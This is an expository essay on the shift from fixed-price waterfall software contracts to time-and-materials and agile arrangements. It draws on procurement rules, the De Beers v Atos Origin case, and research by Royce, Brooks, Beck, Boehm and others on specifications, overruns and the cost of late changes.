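# Why software development moved from fixed-price waterfall contracts to time-and-materials and agile arrangements

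## Software contracts and the waterfall method

Custom software is software that a vendor builds to a client's needs, such as a loan-approval system that an outside firm writes for a bank. For a long time, the client described the whole system in writing, the vendor named a fixed price, and the work then went through successive phases, known as the waterfall method. Since about 2000, many clients and vendors have moved to payment for time worked and to agile development, in which the vendor builds in short cycles and the client looks at working software after each one before choosing what comes next.

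The reasons for the move away from fixed-price waterfall contracts are disputed. A common explanation is that nobody can write down in advance everything a program has to do. Other explanations point to how much the client trusts the vendor, or to the quality of the resulting software. The move was also smaller than its reputation suggests, since fixed-price contracts remain the majority in most published samples. Companies that give programming work to AI systems now face the same difficulty of specifying work in advance, because they have to decide what to tell the systems, and what to forbid them, before they start.

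### What the parties settle before signing

The requirements are what the client needs the software to do. The specification states those requirements in writing, and the parties use it to price the work and later to decide whether the vendor has delivered it. A change request is a formal proposal to alter the specification after the parties sign the contract, usually at a new price.

*Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013) examines 270 software contracts that one large international bank signed between January 2000 and April 2003. It sorts them by what the parties settled before signing and what they left for later.

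In a fixed-price contract, client and vendor agree on the full specification and the price before they sign, and the vendor bears any overrun. Most such contracts also include a clause setting out a procedure for change requests, so the parties can later renegotiate both the specification and the price. A stricter version omits this clause. Managers at the bank told Fink and colleagues that they seldom left it out, because doing so requires the most complete design. Lichtenstein, Finkelstein and Wyss (2018), in *Aligning flexibility with uncertainty in software development arrangements through a contractual typology*, point out that a client without the clause can usually still ask for a change, but the vendor is less likely to agree.

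The parties to a time-and-materials contract sign with only a rough specification and a set of hourly or daily rates, which include the vendor's profit, and work out the details as the project goes on. The client pays for all the hours worked and so bears the cost of any overrun.

A capped time-and-materials contract charges those rates up to a maximum total. It takes more preparation than an uncapped one, because the parties must list the main features and estimate their cost before they can set a sensible maximum.

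In a mixed contract, the client pays a fixed price for some parts of the work and by the hour for others, and each part follows its own rules. Usually, the vendor charges by the hour for writing the specification and technical design, then charges a fixed price for programming and testing.

US federal purchasing rules draw similar lines. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.2* recommends a firm fixed price for work with "reasonably definite functional or detailed specifications", where the buyer can establish a fair price at the outset. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.601 Time-and-materials contracts* (2026) admits hourly payment only where nobody can accurately estimate the extent or duration of the work, and then insists on a ceiling price that the vendor exceeds at its own risk. A federal time-and-materials contract is therefore always a capped one. (An executive order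 of April 2026 has since made fixed price the federal default, according to GSA's *Support of Executive Order 14402*, a memorandum from the government's central purchasing agency, whose buyers now work from a revised text of these rules.)

The Federal Acquisition Regulation also provides for contracts in which the government pays a fixed amount for a set level of effort over a set period, whatever the results. These contracts are mostly for research, and they cover work that the parties can describe only in general terms. The term "fixed-price contract" is best kept for the ordinary case of a specified system for an agreed sum.

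### A project that overruns by 300 days

Suppose a client and vendor estimate that a project will take 1,000 person-days (a person-day is one person's work for one day). The vendor charges $1,000 a day and spends $800 a day on wages and overheads. If the estimate holds, the client pays $1 million and the vendor makes $200,000. But the estimate was too low, and the work takes 1,300 days even though the client has asked for nothing new. The vendor's costs come to $1,040,000 whatever the contract, and the table shows who pays for the extra 300 days.

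| Contract | Client pays | Vendor's result | Extra days paid by client | Extra days absorbed by vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $40,000 loss | 0 | 300 |
| Time-and-materials | $1,300,000 | $260,000 profit | 300 | 0 |
| Capped time-and-materials, maximum $1,100,000, vendor finishes the work | $1,100,000 | $60,000 profit | 100 | 200 |
| Mixed: 200 days of specification by the hour, 800 days of building at a fixed price, each part 30% over | $1,060,000 | $20,000 profit | 60 | 240 |

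Under the time-and-materials contract, the vendor earns $60,000 more than if the estimate had been right. The Federal Acquisition Regulation therefore warns that such contracts give the vendor no profit incentive to control costs, and it requires the government to monitor how the vendor works.

The figures for the capped contract depend on the vendor working past the ceiling, which it may not have to do. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause, *Payments under Time-and-Materials and Labor-Hour Contracts* (2022), the government does not have to pay more than the ceiling, and the vendor does not have to keep working past it unless the government raises it in writing. A vendor that stops at the ceiling in this example has worked 1,100 days and made $220,000. The client has spent $1.1 million on a system that still needs 200 days of work, and must find another $200,000 or do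 without. So a cap limits what the client spends but doesn't guarantee a working system. The clause does require the vendor to give notice when it expects the next 30 days' charges to take the total past 85% of the ceiling. Here that is $935,000, so the client still has at least $165,000 of its budget when it is warned.

Under the mixed contract, the price depends on where the trouble occurs. If all 300 days fall in the building work, the client pays $1 million, as under a fixed price. If they all fall in the specification, the client pays $1.3 million.

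Real overruns seldom have a single cause. Suppose 100 of the 300 extra days went on features the client added. Under a fixed-price contract with a change clause, the client pays for those 100 days at a negotiated price. At the original rate of $1,000 a day, the client's total comes to $1.1 million, and the vendor absorbs the cost of the other 200 days. The two sides therefore have $1,000 at stake each time they dispute whether an extra day was due to a change or part of the original job, and the specification is their main evidence. Under an open time-and-materials contract, they don't need to settle this because the client pays either way.

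The example also assumes that the vendor quoted its bare estimate. A vendor that expects surprises will add a premium. If the vendor in the example had quoted for 1,200 days, the client would have paid $1.2 million even if the work had taken only 1,000. Lichtenstein and colleagues argue that a detailed specification keeps this premium down because it lets the vendor estimate its costs more accurately.

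### The waterfall sequence and the fixed price

In the waterfall method, the vendor finishes each phase of the work before starting the next. It establishes the requirements and writes the specification, then designs the program, writes the code, and tests it. Designers work from the approved specification, programmers work from the approved design, and testers check the code against the specification.

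This order suits a fixed price. Fink and colleagues note that without a detailed specification, the parties to a fixed-price contract cannot agree on the content of the work or what it should cost. They need the specification again when the work is over, since the vendor has earned its money once the system does what the specification requires. If the specification changes halfway through, the price and the test for acceptance both lose their basis. The waterfall method keeps the specification fixed, or at least makes any change formal and puts a price on it.

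The phases also provide natural points for part-payment. Software contracts often tie payments to intermediate deliverables, such as a design, that the client can accept or reject. At the bank, fixed-price contracts with a change clause specified an average of 2.6 such deliverables, compared with 0.6 in open time-and-materials contracts.

A fixed-price contract requires a specification before signing, but in the waterfall method the specification is the product of the first phase. Someone therefore has to do that phase outside the fixed price: the client's own staff, the vendor at its own expense while bidding, or the vendor at an hourly rate. The third arrangement is the usual mixed contract.

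### Royce's paper and the US defence standard

Writers on software usually trace the waterfall sequence to Winston Royce's 1970 conference paper *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, although the word "waterfall" does not appear in it. Royce had spent nine years working on software for planning and running spacecraft missions. He wrote that analysis and coding are enough for a small program that will be used by the people who build it. For a large program that goes to a customer, he drew seven steps: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations.

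Directly after the drawing, Royce wrote that he believed in the concept but that carrying it out as drawn "is risky and invites failure". He warned that developers can only analyse timing, storage, data transfer and similar matters until testing, at the very end, when they first observe them in practice. If the program then fails to fit its limits, a small repair to the code will not be enough. The developers must either change the requirements or substantially redesign the program, which puts them back at the start. Royce expected this to cause an overrun of up to 100% in time, cost or both.

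Royce proposed five remedies. Developers should make a preliminary design before the analysis, document everything, plan and control the testing, and involve the customer formally at several points before delivery. If the program is the first of its kind, they should also build it twice. Royce suggested that on a 30-month project they might spend 10 months on a pilot version, so that the customer receives the second attempt.

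Royce still called the basic approach "fundamentally sound" and wanted more paperwork than most programmers would choose to produce, so it would be wrong to call him an early agile developer on this evidence. He estimated that a 30-page specification gives enough control to buy $5 million of hardware, but that $5 million of software needs about 1,500 pages. He worried mainly that the machine would surprise the engineers, and much less that clients would change their minds. He came closest to the later debate when he observed, in discussing the customer, that people interpret a design in very different ways even after they have agreed on it.

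Many readers seem to have remembered Royce's diagram but not his warning. *Iterative and Incremental Development*, a 1999 column in the programmers' magazine *C++ Report*, offers the plausible guess that managers took one or two of his illustrations and ignored the text around them.

The sequence also entered government purchasing. In June 1985 the US Department of Defense issued DoD-STD-2167, *Defense System Software Development*, a standard for software in mission-critical systems. It requires the vendor to follow a cycle of six phases: requirements analysis, preliminary design, detailed design, coding and testing of single units, integration and testing of components, and testing of each complete software item. In the first phase the vendor must define a complete set of requirements for each item. Once the government has reviewed and approved the resulting specification, it becomes a baseline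 that the vendor can change only through a formal procedure. Before the software is accepted, the vendor must show in one audit that it has tested the software and that the software meets the specified requirements, and in a second that the technical description of the product is complete and up to date.

DOD-STD-2167 is less rigid than its list of phases suggests. It allows several iterations to run at once, each producing a different version of the software, and states that phases within an iteration "typically overlap". Each agency was also to cut the standard down to what its own purchase needed. But every iteration has to start from stated requirements or a revision of them, so a vendor could build in instalments but could not leave the requirements open while doing so. The military revised the standard in 1988 and later cancelled it in favour of MIL-STD-498, according to EverySpec's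 *DOD-STD-2167, Military Standard* (1985), an entry in an online library of standards.

### Contract form and working method are separate choices

Lichtenstein and colleagues pair the waterfall method with fixed-price contracts and agile development with time-and-materials contracts. They argue for this pairing from theory, and the hypotheses they tested on the bank's contracts were about other things, such as price, duration and trust. The pairing is therefore best read as a description of what usually goes together.

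Buyers can and do combine development methods and pricing models in other ways. The British government's current framework for buying digital services, GCA's *Digital Outcomes and Specialists 7*, has a section for agile projects, and under GCA's *Buyer Guide* the buyer chooses the pricing mechanism in that section. British government contracts can also use what the Crown Commercial Service calls incremental fixed price, in which the parties fix the price of each instalment before the vendor begins it. This fits agile work well enough.

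A client can pay for waterfall work by time and materials without any special contract terms. The vendor completes the requirements, design, code and tests strictly in turn, and the client pays for every day of work. Waterfall projects also don't require a vendor. The Department of Defense applied its 1985 standard to government agencies that wrote their own software, where there was no contract price to protect.

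## The case for a fixed price and a complete specification

The vendor picks the programmers, plans their work and decides how to build each part of the system, and the client sees little of this. A fixed price therefore makes the vendor pay for mistakes that it is best able to prevent. US federal purchasing rules describe the firm fixed price as giving the vendor the greatest incentive to control its costs. Principal–agent theory, which economists use to study hiring someone whose effort the employer cannot fully observe, similarly suggests tying pay to results, so long as the person hired can bear the risk of a bad result.

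The other advantages depend on a complete specification. The client can compare bids because every vendor is pricing the same system. A public body knows how much to budget before it commits. The client also has to decide what it wants while changes are still cheap. If two departments disagree about how the system should handle refunds, they have to settle it before anyone writes the code.

### What vendors do under each contract

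For *The Impact of Pricing and Opportunistic Behavior on Information Systems Development*, Kautz (2009) interviewed 12 developers, project managers and salespeople at seven Danish IT firms in late 2004. Their accounts of hourly work support the incentive argument. One developer said they had "much freer hands" on hourly projects because the firm could not end up with unpaid bills. A project manager admitted to chasing clients less for information, since the client pays "when we are busy waiting". Developers also added features that nobody had requested, out of professional pride.

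These interviewees are fairly believable because they worked for the vendors and were describing their own slackness. But Kautz found them through a business school's alumni association and personal contacts, and the interviews don't show how much the slackness cost.

Under a fixed price, a vendor can protect its profit by working efficiently or by delivering less. Developers Kautz interviewed said that when time ran short they cut functions, sometimes without the client's agreement. An acceptance test will catch a missing function if the specification mentions it, but it is much less likely to catch working code that the next programmer will struggle to change. A vendor whose staff cost $800 a day would save $40,000 by skipping 50 days of tidying and documentation, and the client might notice nothing until it wanted a change two years later. Interviews can't show whether fixed-price software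 is worse overall. That would require measuring quality under both kinds of contract.

Vendors can earn more through change requests. They compete for the original contract, but once the client has signed, it has only one vendor to ask for a price. A project manager told Kautz that some large projects have a whole office of people who only manage requirements, and who respond to anything new from the client with "that will be expensive". A vendor that expects many changes can bid low and make up the difference later. Economists have modelled this as a trade-off: the contract that best controls costs also makes changes harder to agree. The client's main defence is a specification with few gaps.

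### Whether clients pay for the vendor's risk

A vendor that bears the cost of overruns can be expected to charge for that risk. Dongus (2015), in *Risk, Governance, and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, looked for signs of this in the records of 81 projects that one large vendor completed between 2005 and 2010. In each, the vendor installed and adapted ready-made business software, the kind used for accounts, purchasing and stock. Before the vendor signed each contract, an independent risk management unit ran a meeting that rated the danger to the vendor's profit as low, medium or high.

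Dongus found that fixed-price projects, including those with capped contracts, received higher risk ratings than time-and-materials projects, after allowing for size, strategic importance and earlier dealings with the client. The difference was significant at the 1% level. Larger projects also received higher ratings, but earlier dealings with the client made no detectable difference.

The vendor clearly saw the extra risk, but clients may not have paid for it, and Dongus did not have quotes for the same work under both types of contract. The profit figures suggest that clients didn't pay for all of it. The vendor's profit margin averaged 29%, but it was about 12 percentage points lower for each step up the risk scale, or about 5 points lower once Dongus removed three outlying projects. If the vendor had charged in full for the risks it saw, the riskier projects should have been at least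 as profitable on average. Dongus also cites earlier research by Gopal and colleagues, who found that vendors' profits were higher under time-and-materials contracts.

So some clients may pay less for protection from overruns than it costs the vendor to provide. That is a good bargain for them as long as the vendor can absorb the losses.

### A few very large overruns

The average overrun is a poor guide to those losses. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that one in six of the IT projects in their sample went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by an average of almost 70%. They stress that a disproportionate number of IT projects have extreme overruns, although IT projects are not especially prone to high overruns on average.

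Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, examined 5,392 IT projects and found that cost overruns follow a power law. In its simplest form, the chance that an overrun X exceeds some size x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α,

where m is the size at which the pattern begins and α sets how quickly large overruns become rare. Under the familiar bell curve, extreme overruns are so rare that a manager can ignore them. Under a power law with a small α, they remain fairly common.

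Percival, a blogger, summarises research comparing types of project, in which the estimate of α for IT is 0.92. At that value, 53% of the projects that exceed any given overrun above m also exceed twice that overrun, and 12% exceed ten times it. In the same research, only 18% of IT projects went more than 50% over budget, but those projects overran by an average of 453%.

If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. Real overruns are finite, because clients cancel projects and vendors run out of money. But the average of past overruns may never stabilize, even over many projects, because one new disaster can change it greatly. A vendor that sets its risk premium from past averages will probably set it too low.

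Suppose a vendor quotes $1 million for projects that it expects to cost $800,000 each. Five in six cost exactly that, and the sixth costs three times as much. The bad project loses $1.4 million, which is the profit on seven good ones, and the vendor has only five. To make an average profit of $200,000 per project, it would have to quote about $1.27 million. Even at that price, a vendor with six such projects has about a one in four chance of meeting two or more bad ones, in which case it loses money on the whole set. (This assumes that the projects go wrong independently. If they share staff or technology, several may go wrong together.)

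An insurer would normally handle such a risk by pooling thousands of similar ones, but few vendors have thousands of projects. Buying insurance would bring back the original problem, because a vendor covered for overruns has less reason to avoid them. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a vendor that quotes $1.27 million may lose the work to one that quotes $1 million without having seen the risk, which leaves the client with the vendor less prepared for an overrun.

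The figures on overruns cover IT projects in general, so they are only a rough guide to what vendors lose on fixed-price contracts for custom software. Still, they suggest that a fixed price protects the client's budget only as far as the vendor is able and willing to absorb a large loss.

### De Beers v Atos Origin

In 2006 the diamond company De Beers undertook to move part of its business from London to Botswana. That part mixed uncut stones from different mines into consistent batches for sale. De Beers wanted new software to track and value the stones, which fall into more than 16,000 categories. The project ended in the English High Court, and the judge's ruling, *De Beers UK Ltd v Atos Origin IT Services UK Ltd* (Edwards-Stuart, 2010), recounts the events in great detail. According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also titled *De Beers UK Ltd v Atos Origin IT Services UK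 Ltd*, the ruling established no new legal principles, so it is useful here for its facts.

Four vendors made De Beers final offers in 2007, before anyone had worked out the detailed requirements. De Beers was therefore comparing the vendors' guesses about the requirements as well as their efficiency. It chose Atos Origin, which had offered £2,965,868. Before fixing the price, De Beers hired Atos under a separate agreement to spend the summer analysing the requirements.

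The analysis went badly. Atos's lead analyst thought the job needed about twice the time allowed. De Beers's staff did not know exactly what they wanted and spent much of the workshops trying to decide, so Atos came away with only a broad outline of the requirements. When the analyst raised his concerns, his project manager replied that they would just have to make assumptions. Atos signed a fixed-price contract in November 2007, with delivery due by the end of June 2008. It later gave the contract's original value as £2.9 million.

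Atos had intended to build the system in short cycles. In December the two companies agreed instead to collect all the requirements first, in intensive workshops, and to make a single delivery at the end. The workshops, held in January and February 2008, showed how much Atos had misunderstood. The list of process requirements grew from 65 to 128, including 22 for a new function that the parties had agreed to add for £415,000. Atos had planned for two business analysts but needed ten.

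In March Atos told De Beers that it could not deliver until October. De Beers accepted a later timetable in April but withheld payment of an invoice for about £324,000. The judge found that it did this simply to put pressure on Atos. On 21 May Atos threatened to suspend work unless De Beers agreed to vary the contract. On 2 June it estimated that finishing would cost £4.6 million more than the original contract value, with no profit for itself. It offered to complete the project on a time-and-materials basis if De Beers waived any claims over the work so far. De Beers had not agreed by the deadline, and on 6 June Atos's staff stopped work and handed in their passes. De Beers then ended the contract.

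Each company accused the other of abandoning the contract. Edwards-Stuart held that Atos had abandoned it, because Atos would finish the project only on terms that De Beers had never accepted. De Beers had also broken the contract by not paying the invoice, and Atos could have suspended work until it was paid, but Atos had stopped work to get a new deal.

The judge also had to decide who should pay for the extra complexity. Atos's expert witness, Martyn Thomas, proposed counting extra work as a change if a reasonable and much cheaper system would have met the requirement as first stated. The judge thought this test might work for a well-understood business process, such as billing at a law firm, but De Beers's operations were unique, so no vendor could say what a reasonable minimum would be. He asked instead whether the work belonged to an activity that the original documents described. For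 example, the description of one step in preparing diamonds for mixing had grown from four lines to almost four pages. He ruled that this was the old requirement in more detail, and that Atos had taken the risk that it would be complicated.

De Beers still could not have relied on its original budget. The judge calculated that if the work had continued, De Beers would have owed Atos about £1.38 million for changes and other claims on top of the original price, an increase of nearly half. He put De Beers's losses at £4.41 million, most of which was another vendor's quote for a replacement system. He then subtracted the £3 million that De Beers would still have had to pay Atos, which left damages of £1,412,715 before interest.

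Edwards-Stuart said this might well be less than Atos would have spent finishing the job. He did not think the result satisfactory, and explained that De Beers had failed to prove it would ever buy a replacement, which ruled out some of its claims. The contract's limit on damages did not help Atos, because it did not cover deliberate default and he found that Atos had known it was breaking the contract. Even so, a vendor facing a large overrun may have found it cheaper to walk away and pay damages, and De Beers had to make do with a modified version of its old software.

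A defender of complete specifications could fairly reply that De Beers and Atos fixed the price without one. The evidence partly supports this defense. Once Atos had assigned enough analysts, they collected most of the main requirements in about six weeks, so a longer and better-staffed analysis in 2007 might have found them before Atos set its price.

It is harder to argue that the contract made De Beers decide what it wanted. Kautz found that clients with a fixed price sometimes hold back staff and knowledge because the vendor bears the cost of the resulting delay. At De Beers, the people who understood the diamond processes were often too busy with their ordinary work to meet Atos's analysts. The finance department settled its requirements in April 2008 at the earliest, five months after the company signed the contract.

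## The agile case against complete requirements in advance

A longer analysis might have spared De Beers and Atos some of their trouble, but the writers who argued for agile development doubt that any analysis could have prevented all of it. In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1987) observed that clients buy software on the assumption that they can specify a satisfactory system in advance, collect bids, and have the winner build and install it. He thought this assumption "fundamentally wrong".

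Brooks was writing 14 years before 17 developers met in Utah, in February 2001, and gave agile development its name. Beck, Beedle and colleagues (2001), in *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*, declared that they valued "customer collaboration over contract negotiation" and "responding to change over following a plan", though they saw some value in contracts and plans too. In the principles published with the Agile Manifesto, they undertook to welcome changed requirements even late in a project, and to deliver working software every few weeks or months. Neither text offers much of an argument. That comes from older papers and from Kent Beck, one of the 17, and it has four premises:

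- Clients find out what they need by using working software.
- Their business changes while the project is under way.
- Interactions between features multiply faster than the features themselves.
- Developers can keep late changes cheap by testing constantly and releasing often.

If all of these hold, a complete early specification is expensive, partly wrong by the time the vendor delivers, and avoidable.

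### Learning from working software

Brooks considered deciding what to build the hardest part of building software. Clients usually don't know which questions they have to answer, and not being able to see the product makes this harder. A floor plan shows at once if the architect has left out a door, but Brooks argued that no drawing does this for software, which consists of several overlapping structures with no natural shape. People also find it hard to imagine how software will behave before they use it. He concluded that, even with an engineer's help, a client cannot state its exact requirements completely and correctly until it has tried some versions of the product.

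He therefore recommended prototypes, which do the main tasks of the planned system but ignore unusual cases and invalid input. Barry Boehm's *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988) described projects that relied on documents instead and whose users were the kind who say "I'll know it when I see it". Developers wrote elaborate specifications of screens that nobody yet understood, then built "large quantities of unusable code" to match.

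Brooks and Boehm drew on experience, and neither measured how much clients learn from a trial version. The amount must vary with the software. A bank clerk who tries a new screen for an hour may want half of it rearranged, but clients learn little from watching a program calculate interest overnight.

### Changes in the business

In 1986, Parnas and Clements pointed out in *A Rational Design Process* that all but the most trivial projects face changes from outside, some of which invalidate earlier design decisions. Brooks added that successful programs face more changes, because people who like a program try to use it for new purposes.

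Changing requirements do more damage the longer the client waits for delivery. If 2% of the requirements change each month, about 4% of the original specification is out of date after two months and about 38% after two years.

Larman and Basili's *Iterative and Incremental Development: A Brief History* (2003) describes how IBM wrote the main flight software for NASA's space shuttle between 1977 and 1980, while the requirements were still changing. IBM's engineers considered the waterfall method ideal but decided they could not apply it strictly. They built the software in 17 cycles of about eight weeks each.

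### Interactions between features

A larger program has more parts that differ from one another, unlike a larger building, which may just have more of the same windows. Brooks argued that because a program's parts interact, its complexity grows much faster than its size.

Whoever writes the specification has to consider how features interact, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of features. A system with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten features make 45 pairs and forty make 780. An online shop, for example, might accept discount codes and gift cards and give refunds. Each feature is easy to describe on its own, but a customer might buy three items with a discount for buying three, pay half the bill with a gift card, and return one item. Someone then has to decide how much to refund, and whether to give it as cash or as credit on the card.

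Most pairs of features never affect each other, and good design reduces the number that do, but anyone writing a complete specification still has to check which ones matter. Parnas and Clements thought people could not fully grasp all the details of a system even with every relevant fact in front of them. They also noted that many details come to light only during programming. In agile development, a programmer who reaches a question about refunds asks the client then, and the client has to answer only the questions that come up.

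### Keeping late changes cheap

As a student, Beck learned that correcting a mistake costs $1 while a team is still settling the requirements and $100,000 once the system is in use. In *Extreme Programming*, Beck (2000) accepted that anyone facing such costs should make the big decisions as early as possible, but he set out to lower those costs.

In *Embracing Change with Extreme Programming*, Beck (1999) explained how his agile method does this. Programmers write an automatic test for each small piece of behaviour before writing the code, and they rerun all the tests whenever they add something. If a change to gift cards breaks refunds, they find out the same day. They put a first version into use within a few months and release updates as often as daily, which keeps each change small. They also keep tidying the code without altering what it does. A representative of the client sits with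 the team full-time to answer questions, whereas De Beers's diamond experts were too busy to give Atos that much time.

Beck's evidence is a story about a life insurance system. The program let each financial transaction draw on several accounts and pay into several others. One afternoon he began to suspect that nobody used this option, and a quick search of the database confirmed it. He and a colleague took 45 minutes to rewrite how the program handled transactions, run about 1,000 tests, and convert the 300,000 stored transactions. Beck estimated that the same correction would have taken five minutes two and a half years earlier, so the delay made it take nine times as long.

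Beck's example is a favourable one because he was removing an option that nobody used, so no clerk had to learn anything new and no other system had to adapt. Boehm described a team that could have made a client's equipment codes easier to understand, but a committee had just made the existing codes a company standard, and better tests would not have made changing them any cheaper.

### The dispute over the cost of change

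In a passage that appears in O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?*, Beck wrote of extreme programming (XP) that a steep rise in the cost of change "makes XP impossible". Jack Ganssle, in *Cheap Changes*, called the idea that Beck's practices lead to cheap changes "claptrap", arguing that decades of research had shown late changes to cost orders of magnitude more than early ones. A supporter of agile methods conceded in Agile Modeling's *Examining the Agile Cost of Change Curve* that Beck had relied on anecdotes.

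The older research is weaker than Ganssle implied. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for the steep rise in costs to Boehm's 1981 textbook and related works. Boehm's data came from large systems of the 1970s, at companies such as IBM and TRW, and showed costs rising about 100-fold before delivery. His data on small projects showed a flatter rise, but that part of his graph is much less well known. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources that drew on real projects, and could no longer obtain the underlying data. One often-repeated table lists nine "studies" of the cost of errors, but four are fictitious examples and only one uses data from several real projects.

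They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time and every defect they fixed. For each stage of the work, they divided the time spent finding and fixing defects by the number of defects removed. The table shows their results for errors that developers had made in the requirements.

| Where the team removed the error | Median time | Slowest tenth took at least |
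|---|---|---|
| Review of the requirements | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Inspection of the design | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Tests of single units of code | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Tests of the units combined | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Tests of the whole system | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

The later tests took two or three times as long per error, but the times varied so much that Menzies and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from chance. They found no rise close to 100-fold for any kind of error.

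This supports Beck's argument, but less than it seems to. The median project lasted about two months, so few errors were old when they were corrected. The data stop at delivery, but Beck wanted to change systems already in use. All the teams followed the same disciplined method, developed by the employer of two of the researchers, and removed 44% of their defects before coding began. The logs also record only corrections of mistakes, whereas a client that changes its mind may need a new design, which is a larger job than correcting an old one.

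In large systems, the cost of change may still rise as Boehm described. Menzies and colleagues mention a report on an extreme programming project with 50 people and half a million lines of code, where the cost of rework grew with the system. They suggest that some early decisions, such as the basic design of an aircraft carrier, may remain too expensive to reverse, while the software for its radar displays can change freely.

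A flat cost curve also weakens the popular argument that agile development's short cycles save money by catching errors early. If late corrections are cheap, catching errors early saves little. Clients would still benefit from short cycles, because they could use part of the system sooner and cancel features they turned out not to want.

### When waiting is cheaper

A simple calculation shows how the four premises fit together. Let a be the extra cost of settling a feature before coding starts, compared with settling it when the team is ready to build it. Let p be the chance that the early decision is wrong, and C the extra cost of a late change. Deciding early then costs a + pC on average. Waiting costs C, because the feature always goes in late (this assumes that the late decision is right). Waiting is therefore cheaper when

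C < a / (1 − p).

If early analysis costs an extra $500 per feature and one early decision in five is wrong, waiting is cheaper as long as a late change costs less than $625. If half the early decisions are wrong, the limit rises to $1,000. Early decisions are more often wrong when clients are inexperienced or their businesses are changing. Interactions between features make early analysis more expensive, and constant testing makes late changes cheaper.

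The agile case therefore needs more than evidence that early specifications are often wrong. If a late change costs $50,000, deciding early is cheaper in this example even when nine in ten decisions are wrong. A client in that position would do well to follow Brooks's advice and try a cheap prototype first, which lowers the chance of a mistake before anyone builds the real system.

Written requirements are still useful under this argument. Parnas and Clements denied that anyone had ever derived a design from requirements in a fully rational way, but they still wanted a thorough requirements document. They warned that without one, programmers who don't know the client's business end up making its decisions by accident. They advised developers to mark the gaps in the document and list likely changes. When something did change, developers were to revise the documents as if they had planned it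 that way from the start, which is the "faking" in the paper's subtitle, *How and Why to Fake It*.

The US Department of Defense came to a similar view. In 1987, a task force chaired by Brooks criticised the department's habit of specifying first and building afterwards. According to Larman and Basili, the department's 1985 standard's principal author later regretted making it so strict, and said he had not heard of iterative development when he wrote it. The standard that replaced it in 1994 let developers leave some requirements open until the final version.

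### Unknown, unwritten and changing requirements

Beck complained that users didn't know what they wanted, contradicted themselves and changed their minds. A client can have one of these problems without the others, though a bank ordering a loan-approval system might have all three.

Some requirements are unknown. The bank wants the system to flag doubtful applications for a second look. If it flags too few, bad loans get through, and if it flags too many, staff start to ignore them. Nobody at the bank knows how many applications it should flag, because nobody has worked with such a system yet.

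The bank knows other requirements but cannot write them down completely. An experienced loan officer can spot a forged payslip but can't list everything that gives it away. The bank also has settled practices for thousands of unusual cases, such as a joint applicant who withdraws after approval but before signing. Its staff could describe any one of these cases if asked, but describing them all would take months.

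Requirements also change. In the seventh month of the project, the regulator introduces a new test of whether borrowers can afford their repayments. The specification, which was correct when the bank approved it, is now wrong.

Suppose the bank could write down everything its staff can put into words, instantly and for free. Unusual cases would mostly stop being a problem, although somebody would still have to check the result. The specification would still omit how the loan officer spots forged payslips, because she can't explain it, and the right number of flags, which the bank can learn only by trying the system. When the regulator introduced its new test, the bank could update the specification at no cost, but the vendor would still have to change the code, and the two would have to agree on who pays.

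Cheaper or longer analysis therefore solves only part of the problem. At De Beers, it might have brought out what the staff already knew, but it is less clear that more workshops would have helped with what they had not yet decided.

In *Agility and Obligation*, IT consultant Gunnar Harde argues that clients cannot describe all their requirements in advance, so the control that a fixed price seems to give them is often an illusion. His only evidence is his own experience. A fixed price does protect a client if the vendor has underestimated work that both sides understood.

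### Systems with stable requirements

Some clients know exactly what they need. If two banks exchange payment messages in a published format, their software must read every field correctly, and trying an early version won't change that requirement. Boehm accepted that completing the documents first was the most effective way to build secure operating systems and compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. The agile argument is weak in such cases because early decisions are unlikely to be wrong.

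Brooks argued that clients replacing an old system never want a new one that does exactly the same, so their requirements may also be incomplete at the start. He was probably right about most clients, because one that was happy with every feature of its old system would have less reason to replace it. But Boehm warned that a badly organised old system is hard to replace piece by piece, because each new part has to work with whatever is left of the old one. A replacement can therefore need a good deal of planning even when its requirements are less settled than the client believes.

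The agile case is hardest to make for safety-critical software, because a mistake can kill people. Larman and Basili answer with examples that include the shuttle's software and the command and control system for the first US Trident submarine, a program of more than a million lines that IBM began in 1972. IBM faced a $100,000 penalty for each day it was late. It divided the work into four time-boxes, which are periods of fixed length, of about six months each, and the project succeeded.

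These projects show that a capable vendor can build life-critical software in cycles, but not that doing so is safer, since Larman and Basili collected successes to promote the method. The Trident team also wrote a substantial specification before it started, so its project is a poor example of leaving the requirements open.

In Boehm's own proposal, the spiral model, the team decides how much to specify based on risk. At the start of each cycle, it asks what is most likely to go wrong. If users may reject the screens, it builds a prototype and writes little down. If the parts of the system may not fit together, it specifies the connections in detail before anyone writes code. A single project can have a full specification for its payment messages and only a sketch of its screens.

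### The Standish Group's figures

Advocates of agile development often support their case with failure rates from the Standish Group, an American research firm. Larman and Basili cite its 1998 report on 23,000 projects, which linked the main causes of failure to waterfall practices and recommended delivering small parts of a system early and often.

Critics have objected to Standish's data and its definition of success. Standish has not published its project records, so outsiders cannot check how it chose or classified the projects. It has traditionally counted a project as successful only if it finished on time and on budget with all the features first specified. By that standard, a vendor can succeed more often by quoting longer schedules and higher prices. A project also counts as unsuccessful if the client tries an early version, drops a third of the planned features as useless and gets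 a system it likes.

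## How agile contracts limit work whose result is left open

A client that expects to drop a third of its planned features needs a contract that lets it do so without a change request. Agile contracts allow this by leaving the final product at least partly open and limiting the work in other ways. They can limit the result by setting what the vendor must produce or how good it must be, and limit effort by capping the hours or money the client will spend. They can also limit authority by settling what the vendor may decide or touch and who may change the priorities. To limit duration, they can end the work on a set date or let one side end it.

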